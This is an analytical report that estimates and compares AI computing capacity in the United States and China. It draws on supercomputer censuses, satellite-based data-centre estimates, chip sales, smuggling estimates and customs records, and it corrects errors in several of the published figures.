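The speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and March 2025, doubling about every nine months. The number of chips in each system and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Power demand doubled each year, and hardware cost nearly doubled.

The nine-month figure describes a line fitted through the 57 leading systems, and the record itself rose more slowly. In 2019 the fastest was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A footnote in the paper gives its 16-bit speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but that is ten times too high. Summit had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips with a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s each:

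27,648 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ = 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

A table elsewhere in the paper has the correct figure, and so does the statement that Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit. The exact ratio is 57. Growth of 57 times in a little over six years is about 1.9 times a year, so the record doubled roughly every 13 months. The difference arises because Summit was far ahead of most systems of its time. Pilz and colleagues note that several machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the later trend, and they can't tell whether those machines were exceptional or the data for those years are too thin.

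Companies owned about 40 per cent of the recorded computing capacity in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. El Capitan, the largest known public system in March 2025, was 22 per cent as fast as Colossus. The growth in companies' share is probably the paper's safest finding, because governments usually disclose their machines and companies often don't, so companies' true share is likely to be even higher. The team suggested that governments could require companies to report their infrastructure, since officials were losing track of the computing capacity in their own countries.

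The United States had about 75 per cent of the recorded capacity in March 2025, and China had about 15 per cent. China's share had been around 40 per cent at the start of 2022, but the team doubted whether that peak was real. Nearly a third of the Chinese capacity recorded for the end of 2021 came from OceanLight, one of the exascale systems that China never entered in the TOP500, and the team was unsure whether its processors counted as AI chips. Without OceanLight, China's share would have been about 31 per cent.

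### How much the census misses

To estimate coverage, Pilz and colleagues compared the chips in their dataset with public estimates of how many existed by the end of 2024.

| Chip | Estimated number | In the dataset | Coverage given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
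| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 (made for China) | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 1 million | none | 0% |

Overall, the team estimated that it covered 10 to 20 per cent of all AI supercomputer capacity. The detailed figures are rough. The numbers in the first row give 18 to 33 per cent, slightly below the published range. The upper estimate of 4.5 million chips looks too high in hindsight, since Nvidia's own total for sales outside China had reached only 4 million by October 2025.

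The paper's summary puts coverage of Nvidia's chips for China at about 2 per cent, but 2,000 chips out of at least 1.2 million is less than 0.2 per cent. The higher figure may include 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, probably owned. The team left those out of the analysis because it did not know whether they were at a single site.

The dataset's coverage depends heavily on whether a company benefits from publicizing a system. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to advertise large installations. Google used its TPUs in its own data centres and had little reason to describe more than a few of them. The dataset includes 43 per cent of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned at the end of 2024, but 5 per cent of Google's and none of Apple's.

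The census is therefore a poor guide to chip makers' market shares, as the team warned. Measured by speed, Nvidia chips made up 86 per cent of the recorded capacity with a known chip type, and Google chips made up 2.3 per cent. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, gives Nvidia about 66 per cent and Google about 22 per cent. Google's share had grown in the meantime, but it is unlikely to have grown tenfold.

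### Two ratios from the same data

At 16-bit precision, the American systems in the dataset total 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the Chinese systems total 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of 4.8 to 1. In H100-equivalents, the totals are 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. The paper describes the second ratio as almost nine to one, which is higher than rounding in the totals can explain.

The ratios differ because of how the team converted speeds into H100-equivalents. It divided each system's speed at the lowest precision its chips supported, down to 8 bits, by the 8-bit speed of an H100. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a system with only a 16-bit speed counts for half as many H100-equivalents as it would if both speeds were measured at 16 bits. A cluster of H100s gets the same count at either precision.

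The published totals show how often this happened. If the team had used 16 bits throughout, the American total would have been about 920,000 H100-equivalents and the Chinese total about 192,000. The published American total is 92 per cent of the 16-bit figure, and the Chinese total is 57 per cent. Assuming every system was counted either in full or at half, about 85 per cent of American capacity had an 8-bit speed on record, compared with about 15 per cent of Chinese capacity.

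Some Chinese chips, such as OceanLight's, can't do fast 8-bit arithmetic. But the team often had only a reported total for a Chinese system, without the type of chip, and probably had no 8-bit speed for many of those systems. If so, the larger 8-bit ratio partly reflects missing information. The 16-bit ratio is a better basis for comparison, but it may make China look stronger than it is, because Chinese announcements often leave out the precision and some speeds entered as 16-bit may be 8-bit.

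### Whether the American lead survives the gaps

A low coverage rate would distort countries' shares only if it differed between countries. Pilz and colleagues compared their data on China with an estimate by IDC and found that they had captured between 10 and 20 per cent of the country's 16-bit capacity in each year from 2020 to 2024. They had no similar estimate for other countries. If they had captured 20 per cent of American capacity and 10 per cent of Chinese, the true ratio of American to Chinese capacity would be 2.4 to 1, and if the rates were reversed, it would be 9.6 to 1.

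The chip counts allow a narrower estimate. At 16 bits, the TPU v5e, one of Google's smaller chips, is about a fifth as fast as an H100, so the TPUs missing from the dataset might be equivalent to 800,000 H100s. The missing H20s, H800s and A800s might be equivalent to between 210,000 and 350,000 H100s. If all the TPUs were in the United States and all the other chips in China, adding them would lower the ratio to between 3.2 and 4.3.

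The dataset also lacks at least 1.7 million H100s and H200s. If three-quarters of them were in the United States and none in China, the ratio of US to Chinese capacity would rise to between 5.5 and 7.4. If China also had 100,000 smuggled H100s, in line with an estimate the paper cites, the ratio would be between 4.6 and 5.9. These calculations leave out chips made by Chinese companies, and they count some Chinese hardware twice if the dataset already includes it under an unknown chip type. Still, the United States has at least three times as much capacity as China in every version. The evidence supports a lead of that order in early 2025, but it is not precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 4.8 from one of 3.5 or 7.

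Later figures also show a small Chinese share. According to a report in *Weekly*, from the newsletter chipbriefing, Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is under 8 per cent of the more than 15 million that Epoch AI estimated for the world at about the same time. China's share in the 2025 dataset was at most 11 per cent, also measured in H100-equivalents. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the dataset records where machines are located and the later figure records who holds the chips.

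### Data centres seen from above

A large AI data centre is hard to hide, because it needs equipment outdoors to get rid of its heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database that uses this fact, starting with 13 sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database describes how analysts recognise a site from its cooling units, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. They then estimate its computing capacity in four steps:

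1. Count the cooling units and fans in a high-resolution image, and measure the fans.
2. Estimate how much heat the units can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. Divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, which leaves the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power.
4. Divide the IT power by the power needed per chip, including its share of the server and network. If nobody has disclosed the chip, assume the type that the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

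Epoch AI assumes that servers not made by Nvidia need 1.74 watts of IT power for every watt of chip power. For example, it would estimate that a site with 100 megawatts of IT power holds about 57,000 chips if it uses such servers and each chip is rated at 1,000 watts.

Permits provide a check on estimates of cooling capacity. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, from which the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Elsewhere, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other estimates available to Epoch AI, but only after the team had adjusted the model using those same cases. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

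Misidentified equipment causes larger errors. The model first gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. The method is also hard for others to repeat exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its approach but not detailed instructions for reading the images.

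Satellite images can track a site in a country that publishes few permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the growth of Huawei's campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, building by building. Analysts judged that one building was running in June 2025 because the fans on its cooling towers had left coloured streaks in the image, a sign that they were spinning. In March 2026 a second building had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they did not count it as operating until May. By August three buildings were operating, with an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

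Even this estimate depends partly on Chinese reports, because Epoch AI assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district. The campus would have a peak of about 80 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That is a large part of the 125 exaFLOP/s or more that Hohhot claims for the whole city, though the two figures may refer to different dates and precisions.

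### The largest sites in late 2026

By late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power capacity, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of these capacities.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
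| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, China (August) | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger because its recent Nvidia chips are more efficient than Horinger's Huawei Ascend chips. Colossus 2 also has more computing capacity than all 470 systems in the 2025 analysis combined.

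Growth has been faster than the 2025 projections. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to project a leading system of about 1 million H100-equivalents in June 2027. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated that the Colossus 2 site had 1.11 million in August 2026, ten months before the projected date, and the estimate rose by a third over the following three months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened in August 2024.

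Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage is far better than in the 2025 dataset, but the database is no better for comparing countries. Globaia, which maps the sites, notes in *The Build-out* that only three were Chinese when the database had 86 sites, and attributes this to the limits of what analysts can verify from open sources. The database also lacks many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a good deal of capacity.

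### Chips counted from company accounts

Sales data can be used to estimate the total number of AI chips without finding the buildings that house them. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's reported revenue by estimated chip prices, but it has to adapt this method for other companies. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue. It then divides that spending by a TPU price estimated from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's likely profit margin. Huawei discloses much less, so Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

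The estimates can change substantially when new evidence appears. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in March it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after it began using figures Amazon had disclosed. In January it had raised its estimate of the total computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36 per cent, but the estimated number of chips by only 5 per cent, because it now assumed that Google had moved to newer models sooner.

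The changelog also weakens one of the checks on the Nvidia figures. When Epoch AI corrected an error in its program, its estimate of H100 and H200 sales was higher than the number Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back down. That was a reasonable use of the evidence, but it means the close match with Nvidia's figure is partly a result of the adjustment.

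The counts are also not independent of one another. The data centre estimates often use Epoch AI's data on chip owners to identify the type of chip, and the 46 per cent coverage figure compares the sites with the total from its sales data. An error in the sales estimates would carry over into both. The figures in the newspaper report that chipbriefing quotes came from Epoch AI, Cleanview and SemiAnalysis, so agreement between published totals may only reflect a shared source.

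### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips at the original Colossus, which had grown to about 276,000 H100-equivalents by June. The user is Anthropic, a competing AI developer that agreed in May 2026 to take all of the site's capacity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, based on financial filings, analysts' reports and the developers' disclosures of electrical power. It puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind at about 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. The ranges are wide for laboratories that belong to larger companies. Google DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among the laboratory,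 its other products and its cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users, own very little of the hardware they use, so a count by owner would almost entirely omit them.

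## Estimates of how much AI computing China has

In 2025 and 2026, analysts published several estimates of China's AI computing capacity, with central figures ranging from about half a million to almost 3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The evidence is poor, especially on smuggling and on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The analysts also differed over which chips to count as Chinese.

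### Location, ownership and use

An analyst can credit a chip to the country where it is located, the company that owns it or the company that uses it. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) cites a newspaper report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the chips would equal about 90,000 H100s. An analyst could count them as Malaysian by location, Aolani's by ownership or Chinese by use.

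American developers rent on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Comparing developers therefore requires measuring use, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines as the capacity a developer devotes to research and to running its models, whoever owns the chips.

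A government should count computing by where it is located if it wants to know what China could still use after foreign suppliers cut it off, and by who uses it if it wants to know what Chinese companies can train this year.

### Adding up the chips

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk made the most complete supply-side count, adding the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented:

| Source of chips | H100e | 90 per cent range |
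|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million, close to the 1.6 million that China's official figure for the end of 2025 would represent at 16-bit precision.

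Zakaria was most confident in the estimate of legal imports, because the sellers are public companies that file accounts. The H20 accounts for nearly half of that estimate and the H800 for another quarter. Nvidia could sell the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to China for about a year, and Chinese customers bought around 116,000 of them.

Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, and at least nine smaller makers supplied the rest. Chip counts alone can mislead because chips differ in speed. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, had sold an estimated 470,000 chips, against 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, but the combined speed of T-Head's chips was only a seventh of the 910Cs'.

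The smuggling estimate is much weaker. For 2024, Zakaria used an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with a median of 140,000 chips and a 90 per cent interval of 17,500 to 780,000. He counted each chip as one H100e, arguing that smugglers would choose the best chips available.

For 2025 he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range, repeats this many times (here 200,000) and gives the spread of the results. The median was 312,000 H100e, up from 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of Supermicro, a server maker, to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. One criminal case thus raised the median by 30 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on what investigators happen to have uncovered.

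The overall range is probably too wide for a 90 per cent interval. It comes from adding the four lower limits and then the four upper limits, which assumes that every part of the estimate is extreme in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be closer to 2.3 to 3.9 million. However, some errors could well run in the same direction, because the estimates of smuggling and renting both rely on incomplete public reports and are both too low if those reports miss a lot. A fair range is therefore probably wider than 2.3 to 3.9 million but narrower than the overall range.

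### Huawei's output

Huawei needs two scarce components for each AI chip. One is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The other is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and placed beside the logic die.

The supply of logic chips does not seem to be the tighter limit on China's AI chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Under the paper's baseline forecast, Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. Huawei also obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, by ordering them through another company in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

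American officials have given a much lower figure for Huawei's AI chip production than most analysts. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated that it had made 800,000. Kessler may have left out chips that used TSMC's dies, which would account for much of the gap. He also had a reason to prefer a low figure, because it would suggest that the export controls he was defending work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a reason to prefer a high one, because he wanted to sell to China. He said that China was "right behind us", a remark that Blablová and Rahman set out to rebut.

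For 2026, Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production from its supply of memory. The largest uncertainty was how much foreign HBM remained from the stock that Chinese companies had built up before American controls on it took effect. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The companies had about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. If 80 per cent went to Huawei, it had 166 million gigabytes.
2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. They contain 97 million gigabytes.
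3. About a fifth of chips fail during final assembly, so Huawei would have used 122 million gigabytes to make them.
4. That leaves 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

Epoch AI then raised the figure of 280,000 chips to 430,000, because it assumed that memory smuggled in 2025 had left part of the stock unused. It added 240,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 were Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e, which is less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expected from Nvidia.

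The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the 750,000 figure for the 950PR came from a press report of Huawei's plans. The estimate of smuggled memory is even more speculative. Analysts had noticed unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. Epoch AI treated the excess revenue as coming from smuggling and divided it by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte to estimate the amount of memory. It advised readers to regard the result as a scenario.

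About a third of the estimated chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expected the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. It expected that Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, would reach the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips a year by 2028, when Nvidia might be making the equivalent of nearly 100 million.

### A forecast for 2026 and what followed

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100s to a B300, that is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. He expected about 60 per cent of this computing power to come from legally imported H200s and 25 per cent from Huawei chips. Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad illegally through proxies, would supply the rest. He did not count rented chips.

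The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so his forecast implied about 480,000 H200s. Deliveries started late. In mid-July Kessler said they had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by late August, as ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported, although Washington had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese company. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the sales made up less than 1 per cent of the quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue.

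In August, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no data-centre revenue from China. Nvidia nevertheless sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, in that quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). This was only about 2 per cent of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. On 17 November Kress announced that the company would stop shipping these chips to China, according to *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (Caixin, 2026).

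Epoch AI estimated that an H200 cost $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy 75,000 to 96,000 of them. The earlier quarter adds at most 36,000, so China received perhaps 75,000 to 130,000, between a sixth and just over a quarter of what Grunewald had expected. Both governments let the chips through slowly, which was hard to predict.

Grunewald seems, by contrast, to have underestimated Huawei. He forecast about 80,000 B300-equivalents because he expected a shortage of HBM, but Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e converts to about 350,000. Much of the difference comes from the 750,000 chips that Huawei designed to work without HBM. If Epoch AI is right, the year's total falls within Grunewald's interval, but most of it is Huawei hardware with weaker software, and much of that hardware has slow memory. For training a large model, 100,000 H100e of Ascend 950PRs are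 a poor substitute for 100,000 H200s. IFP had estimated that Chinese laboratories with access to Hopper chips could build training supercomputers as capable as American ones at 50 per cent higher cost.

### Working back from use

Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk approached the question from the other end and asked how many chips China would need for the AI work it was doing. He and Zakaria did not share their results until both had finished. Corvino's calculation has five steps:

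1. Estimate how many H100e would have to run continuously to answer every request to Chinese AI systems. He put this at 237,000.
2. Allow for quiet hours and spare capacity. If chips that serve users are busy 55 per cent of the time, China needs 237,000 / 0.55, or 431,000.
3. Add the chips for training. He estimated 298 million H100e-hours of training a year and assumed that a training cluster runs for four months of the year at 80 per cent utilisation, or 2,336 hours. Dividing one by the other gives 128,000.
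4. Add the two to get a minimum of about 558,000.
5. Divide by the share of all China's chips that are doing anything at a given moment, which he took to be 20 per cent. The result is 2.8 million.

Most of the first step is informed guesswork. The largest item, at 50,000 H100e, is AI that businesses build into their own software. Corvino started from an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used over a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used over 10 billion, which is at least 290 trillion tokens in total. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, processing them would keep about 41,000 H100e busy all year. He scaled this up to include OpenAI's American competitors, largely based on his impression of how successful they were, and assumed that Chinese businesses used 40 per cent as much.

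He was least sure of his estimate for surveillance, military and industrial systems, which was 45,000 H100e and had almost no public evidence behind it. His estimate of about 1,000 H100e for 300 million casual users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, looks low. At the rate he used for businesses, they would need over 15,000, unless their requests go to much smaller models.

The training estimate uses a better source, DeepSeek's disclosure that it trained its V3 model in 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. Corvino multiplied this by 1.5 because he thought Chinese laboratories understated how much computing they used, then estimated how many such runs 20 organisations would make. His annual total is equivalent to about 70 such runs.

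The last step affects the estimate most. The estimate is 5.6 million if 10 per cent of the chips are active and 1.9 million if 30 per cent are. Corvino based this range on conversations and figures other people had proposed.

That step also appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, both those waiting for requests and those in training clusters between runs, but he divides it by the share of chips that are active. In his model, the chips in use amount to 237,000 H100e for inference and, averaged over the year, 34,000 for training. If these are 20 per cent of the total, China has about 1.4 million H100e, and the range becomes 0.9 to 2.7 million.

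The close agreement between Corvino's and Zakaria's totals is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Zakaria's 2.8 million also includes more than a million rented chips, while Corvino described his total as China's installed stock. It is fairer to compare Zakaria's 1.8 million chips in China with the corrected 1.4 million, and those figures are about as close as such rough methods can be expected to get.

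Corvino's growth scenarios show another limit of the method. If AI use in China grew fivefold in 2026, the rate at which he thought it had been growing worldwide, his formula would require about 11 million H100e by the end of the year, far more than any supply estimate. Chinese companies would have had to keep their chips busier, run more efficient models or turn users away.

### Customs records

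In December 2026, SemiAnalysis used trade statistics to argue that far more restricted chips had reached China than most estimates suggested. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compared Taiwan's recorded server exports to China with China's recorded server imports from Taiwan, where most AI servers originate. China's figure was 75 times Taiwan's.

Taiwan records the country a shipment goes to, while China records the country where the goods were made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and an import from Taiwan in China's. The gap shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not that anyone broke the law. Companies route goods through regional warehouses for ordinary reasons, and the customs category also covers general-purpose servers that need no licence. Nanos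 and colleagues acknowledge both points and note that Taiwan's records do not match American ones either.

Their better evidence is the price. They divided the value of shipments linked to Indonesia and Malaysia by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000, above the average for servers sent to the United States. The average had risen sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less. If they cost $20,000 each and an AI server with eight chips costs $500,000, 79 per cent of the units would have to be AI servers to produce an average of $400,000. If the AI hardware was instead shipped as whole racks of 72 chips at about $5 million each, the price implied by the ByteDance deal in Malaysia, only 8 per cent of the units would need to be racks. In both cases AI hardware would make up at least 95 per cent of the value.

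Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $50,000 to $69,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 160,000 to 220,000 chips. If all were B200s, they would equal 400,000 to 550,000 H100s in computing power. However, the records may include Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales, and an average price can't separate smuggled chips from licensed ones. Subtracting those sales would leave 310,000 to 430,000 H100 equivalents.

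Nanos and colleagues also give a larger total, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. They believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source. An H100 cluster provides about 700 H100e per megawatt and a Blackwell site about 1,200, so 1.5 gigawatts would be between 1.1 and 1.8 million H100e. That is two to four times Zakaria's median for smuggling, though it covers a period nearly a year longer.

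SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells the supply-chain data behind the charts, and the article, part of which is paywalled, repeatedly refers readers to those products. Calling smuggling "undeniable" and the public statistics "infallible" helps to sell subscriptions. But anyone can check the customs records, and the average price is hard to explain without a large trade in AI servers. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate deserves less weight because it relies on private sources that outsiders can't examine.

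### The estimates in one unit

The conversions below use 2.5 H100s to a B300.

| Estimate | What it covers | Millions of H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply | In China or rented abroad | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |
| ChinaTalk, supply | In China only | 1.8 | 1.1–3.0 |
| ChinaTalk, use | Minimum for current work | 0.56 | None given |
| ChinaTalk, use | Whole stock | 2.8 | 1.9–5.6 |
| ChinaTalk, use | Whole stock, idle time counted once | 1.4 | 0.9–2.7 |
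| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | None given | 1.1–1.8 |
| Grunewald | Acquired in 2026 | 0.8 | 0.4–1.5 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's production in 2026 | 0.88 | None given |

Most of the ChinaTalk evidence dates from the end of 2025 or soon after. Zakaria's 1.8 million, plus Huawei's estimated production, the licensed H200s and the customs estimate of smuggling, comes to a little over 3 million H100e in China by the end of 2026. This total excludes other Chinese chip makers' production during the year. Errors in the starting figure carry over, so the true number could easily be 2 million or 5 million.

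### How far ahead the United States is

Pilz, the lead author of the 2025 census of AI supercomputers, and Saif Khan compared the two countries in a report of December 2026. They gave several ratios:

| Comparison | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Access of the top five developers | 10 to 1 (80 per cent interval 6 to 18) |
| The same, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |
| National totals by location | 11 to 1 |
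| National totals by user | 8.1 to 1 |

The ratio of American to Chinese computing falls when computing is counted by user, because Chinese companies rent chips outside China. Suppose China has one unit of computing at home and the United States has 11. If Chinese companies rented another third of a unit in the United States, China would use 1.33 units and American companies 10.67, a ratio of 8 to 1. Rentals equal to about a third of China's own stock would therefore explain the difference. Zakaria estimates that rentals equal 56 per cent of the stock in China, which would lower the ratio to about 7 to 1.

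American companies also use data centres in other countries. Counting by user therefore raises the American total, which partly offsets the effect. Counting by owner would give yet another result. Epoch AI's figures imply that the five big US companies alone own at least 14 million of the world's 20 million H100e, nearly eight times what Zakaria found in China.

Whether an estimate compares developers or countries matters because leading developers use only part of a country's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. Cloud customers, recommendation systems and other services use much of the rest. If the US-to-China ratio is 10 for the top five developers and 8.1 for all users, the top five's share of the national total is about a quarter larger in the United States than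 in China.

Analysts also have to decide how many of a large company's chips to attribute to its AI developer. Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips is hard to estimate, and the problem is worse in China because the five main laboratories in Corvino's model belong to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. An analyst who counted all of ByteDance's chips but only DeepMind's share of Google's would understate the American lead.

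Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the ratio of 10 had held then, the top five Chinese developers would have had about 610,000, with an interval of 340,000 to 1 million. That is hard to reconcile with the higher estimates of rented computing. Grunewald noted that a single cluster that Oracle was building for ByteDance in South-East Asia might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents (about 625,000 H100e) by the summer of 2026. American developers also grew quickly in 2026, so the ratio could still be right for December, but one or two large contracts could change it noticeably.

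Measuring computing capacity by memory bandwidth narrows the gap between the United States and China, because the chips China has are stronger in memory than in arithmetic. Blablová and Rahman found that China's top developers still relied mainly on Nvidia, and most of the chips Nvidia sold legally to China were H20s. An H20 counts for eight times as much when measured by bandwidth, which would raise Zakaria's total for China from 2.8 million to 4.4 million. The newest American chips would not count for more, since a B300 equals about two and a half H100s by either measure. China's total would therefore rise by 55 per cent while the American total hardly changed, and an American lead of 10 to 1 would fall to about 6.4 to 1, close to what Pilz and Khan report.

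Measuring by bandwidth instead of speed also raises the estimate for Huawei's 2026 chips, but by less, from Epoch AI's 880,000 H100e to about 1.15 million. The lower ratio is the better guide to how many users each country's developers can serve, and the ratio of 10 is the better guide to what they can train.

The range of 6 to 18 is an 80 per cent interval, so it looks narrower than it should beside the other estimates. With the same uncertainty, a 90 per cent interval would run from about 5 to 21. That includes the "roughly seven times" that Dan Wang gave without a definition in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026. The 2025 census found a ratio of 4.8 at 16 bits, but it covered only known supercomputers and counted them by location. The lead probably also grew after the census, since Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make about 25 times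 as much computing as Huawei in 2026, a much higher ratio than any estimate for existing stocks.

Khan has taken a side in the policy debate. He co-authored IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), which called such exports a substantial departure from a strategy of denying China powerful AI computing. This could bias the result in either direction, because a supporter of controls can cite a large lead as proof that they work or a small one as a reason to tighten them. The larger concern is that Khan and Pilz's ratios may share assumptions with Epoch AI's figures, since Epoch AI thanked Khan for comments on its Huawei report and Pilz worked with Epoch AI on the 2025 census.

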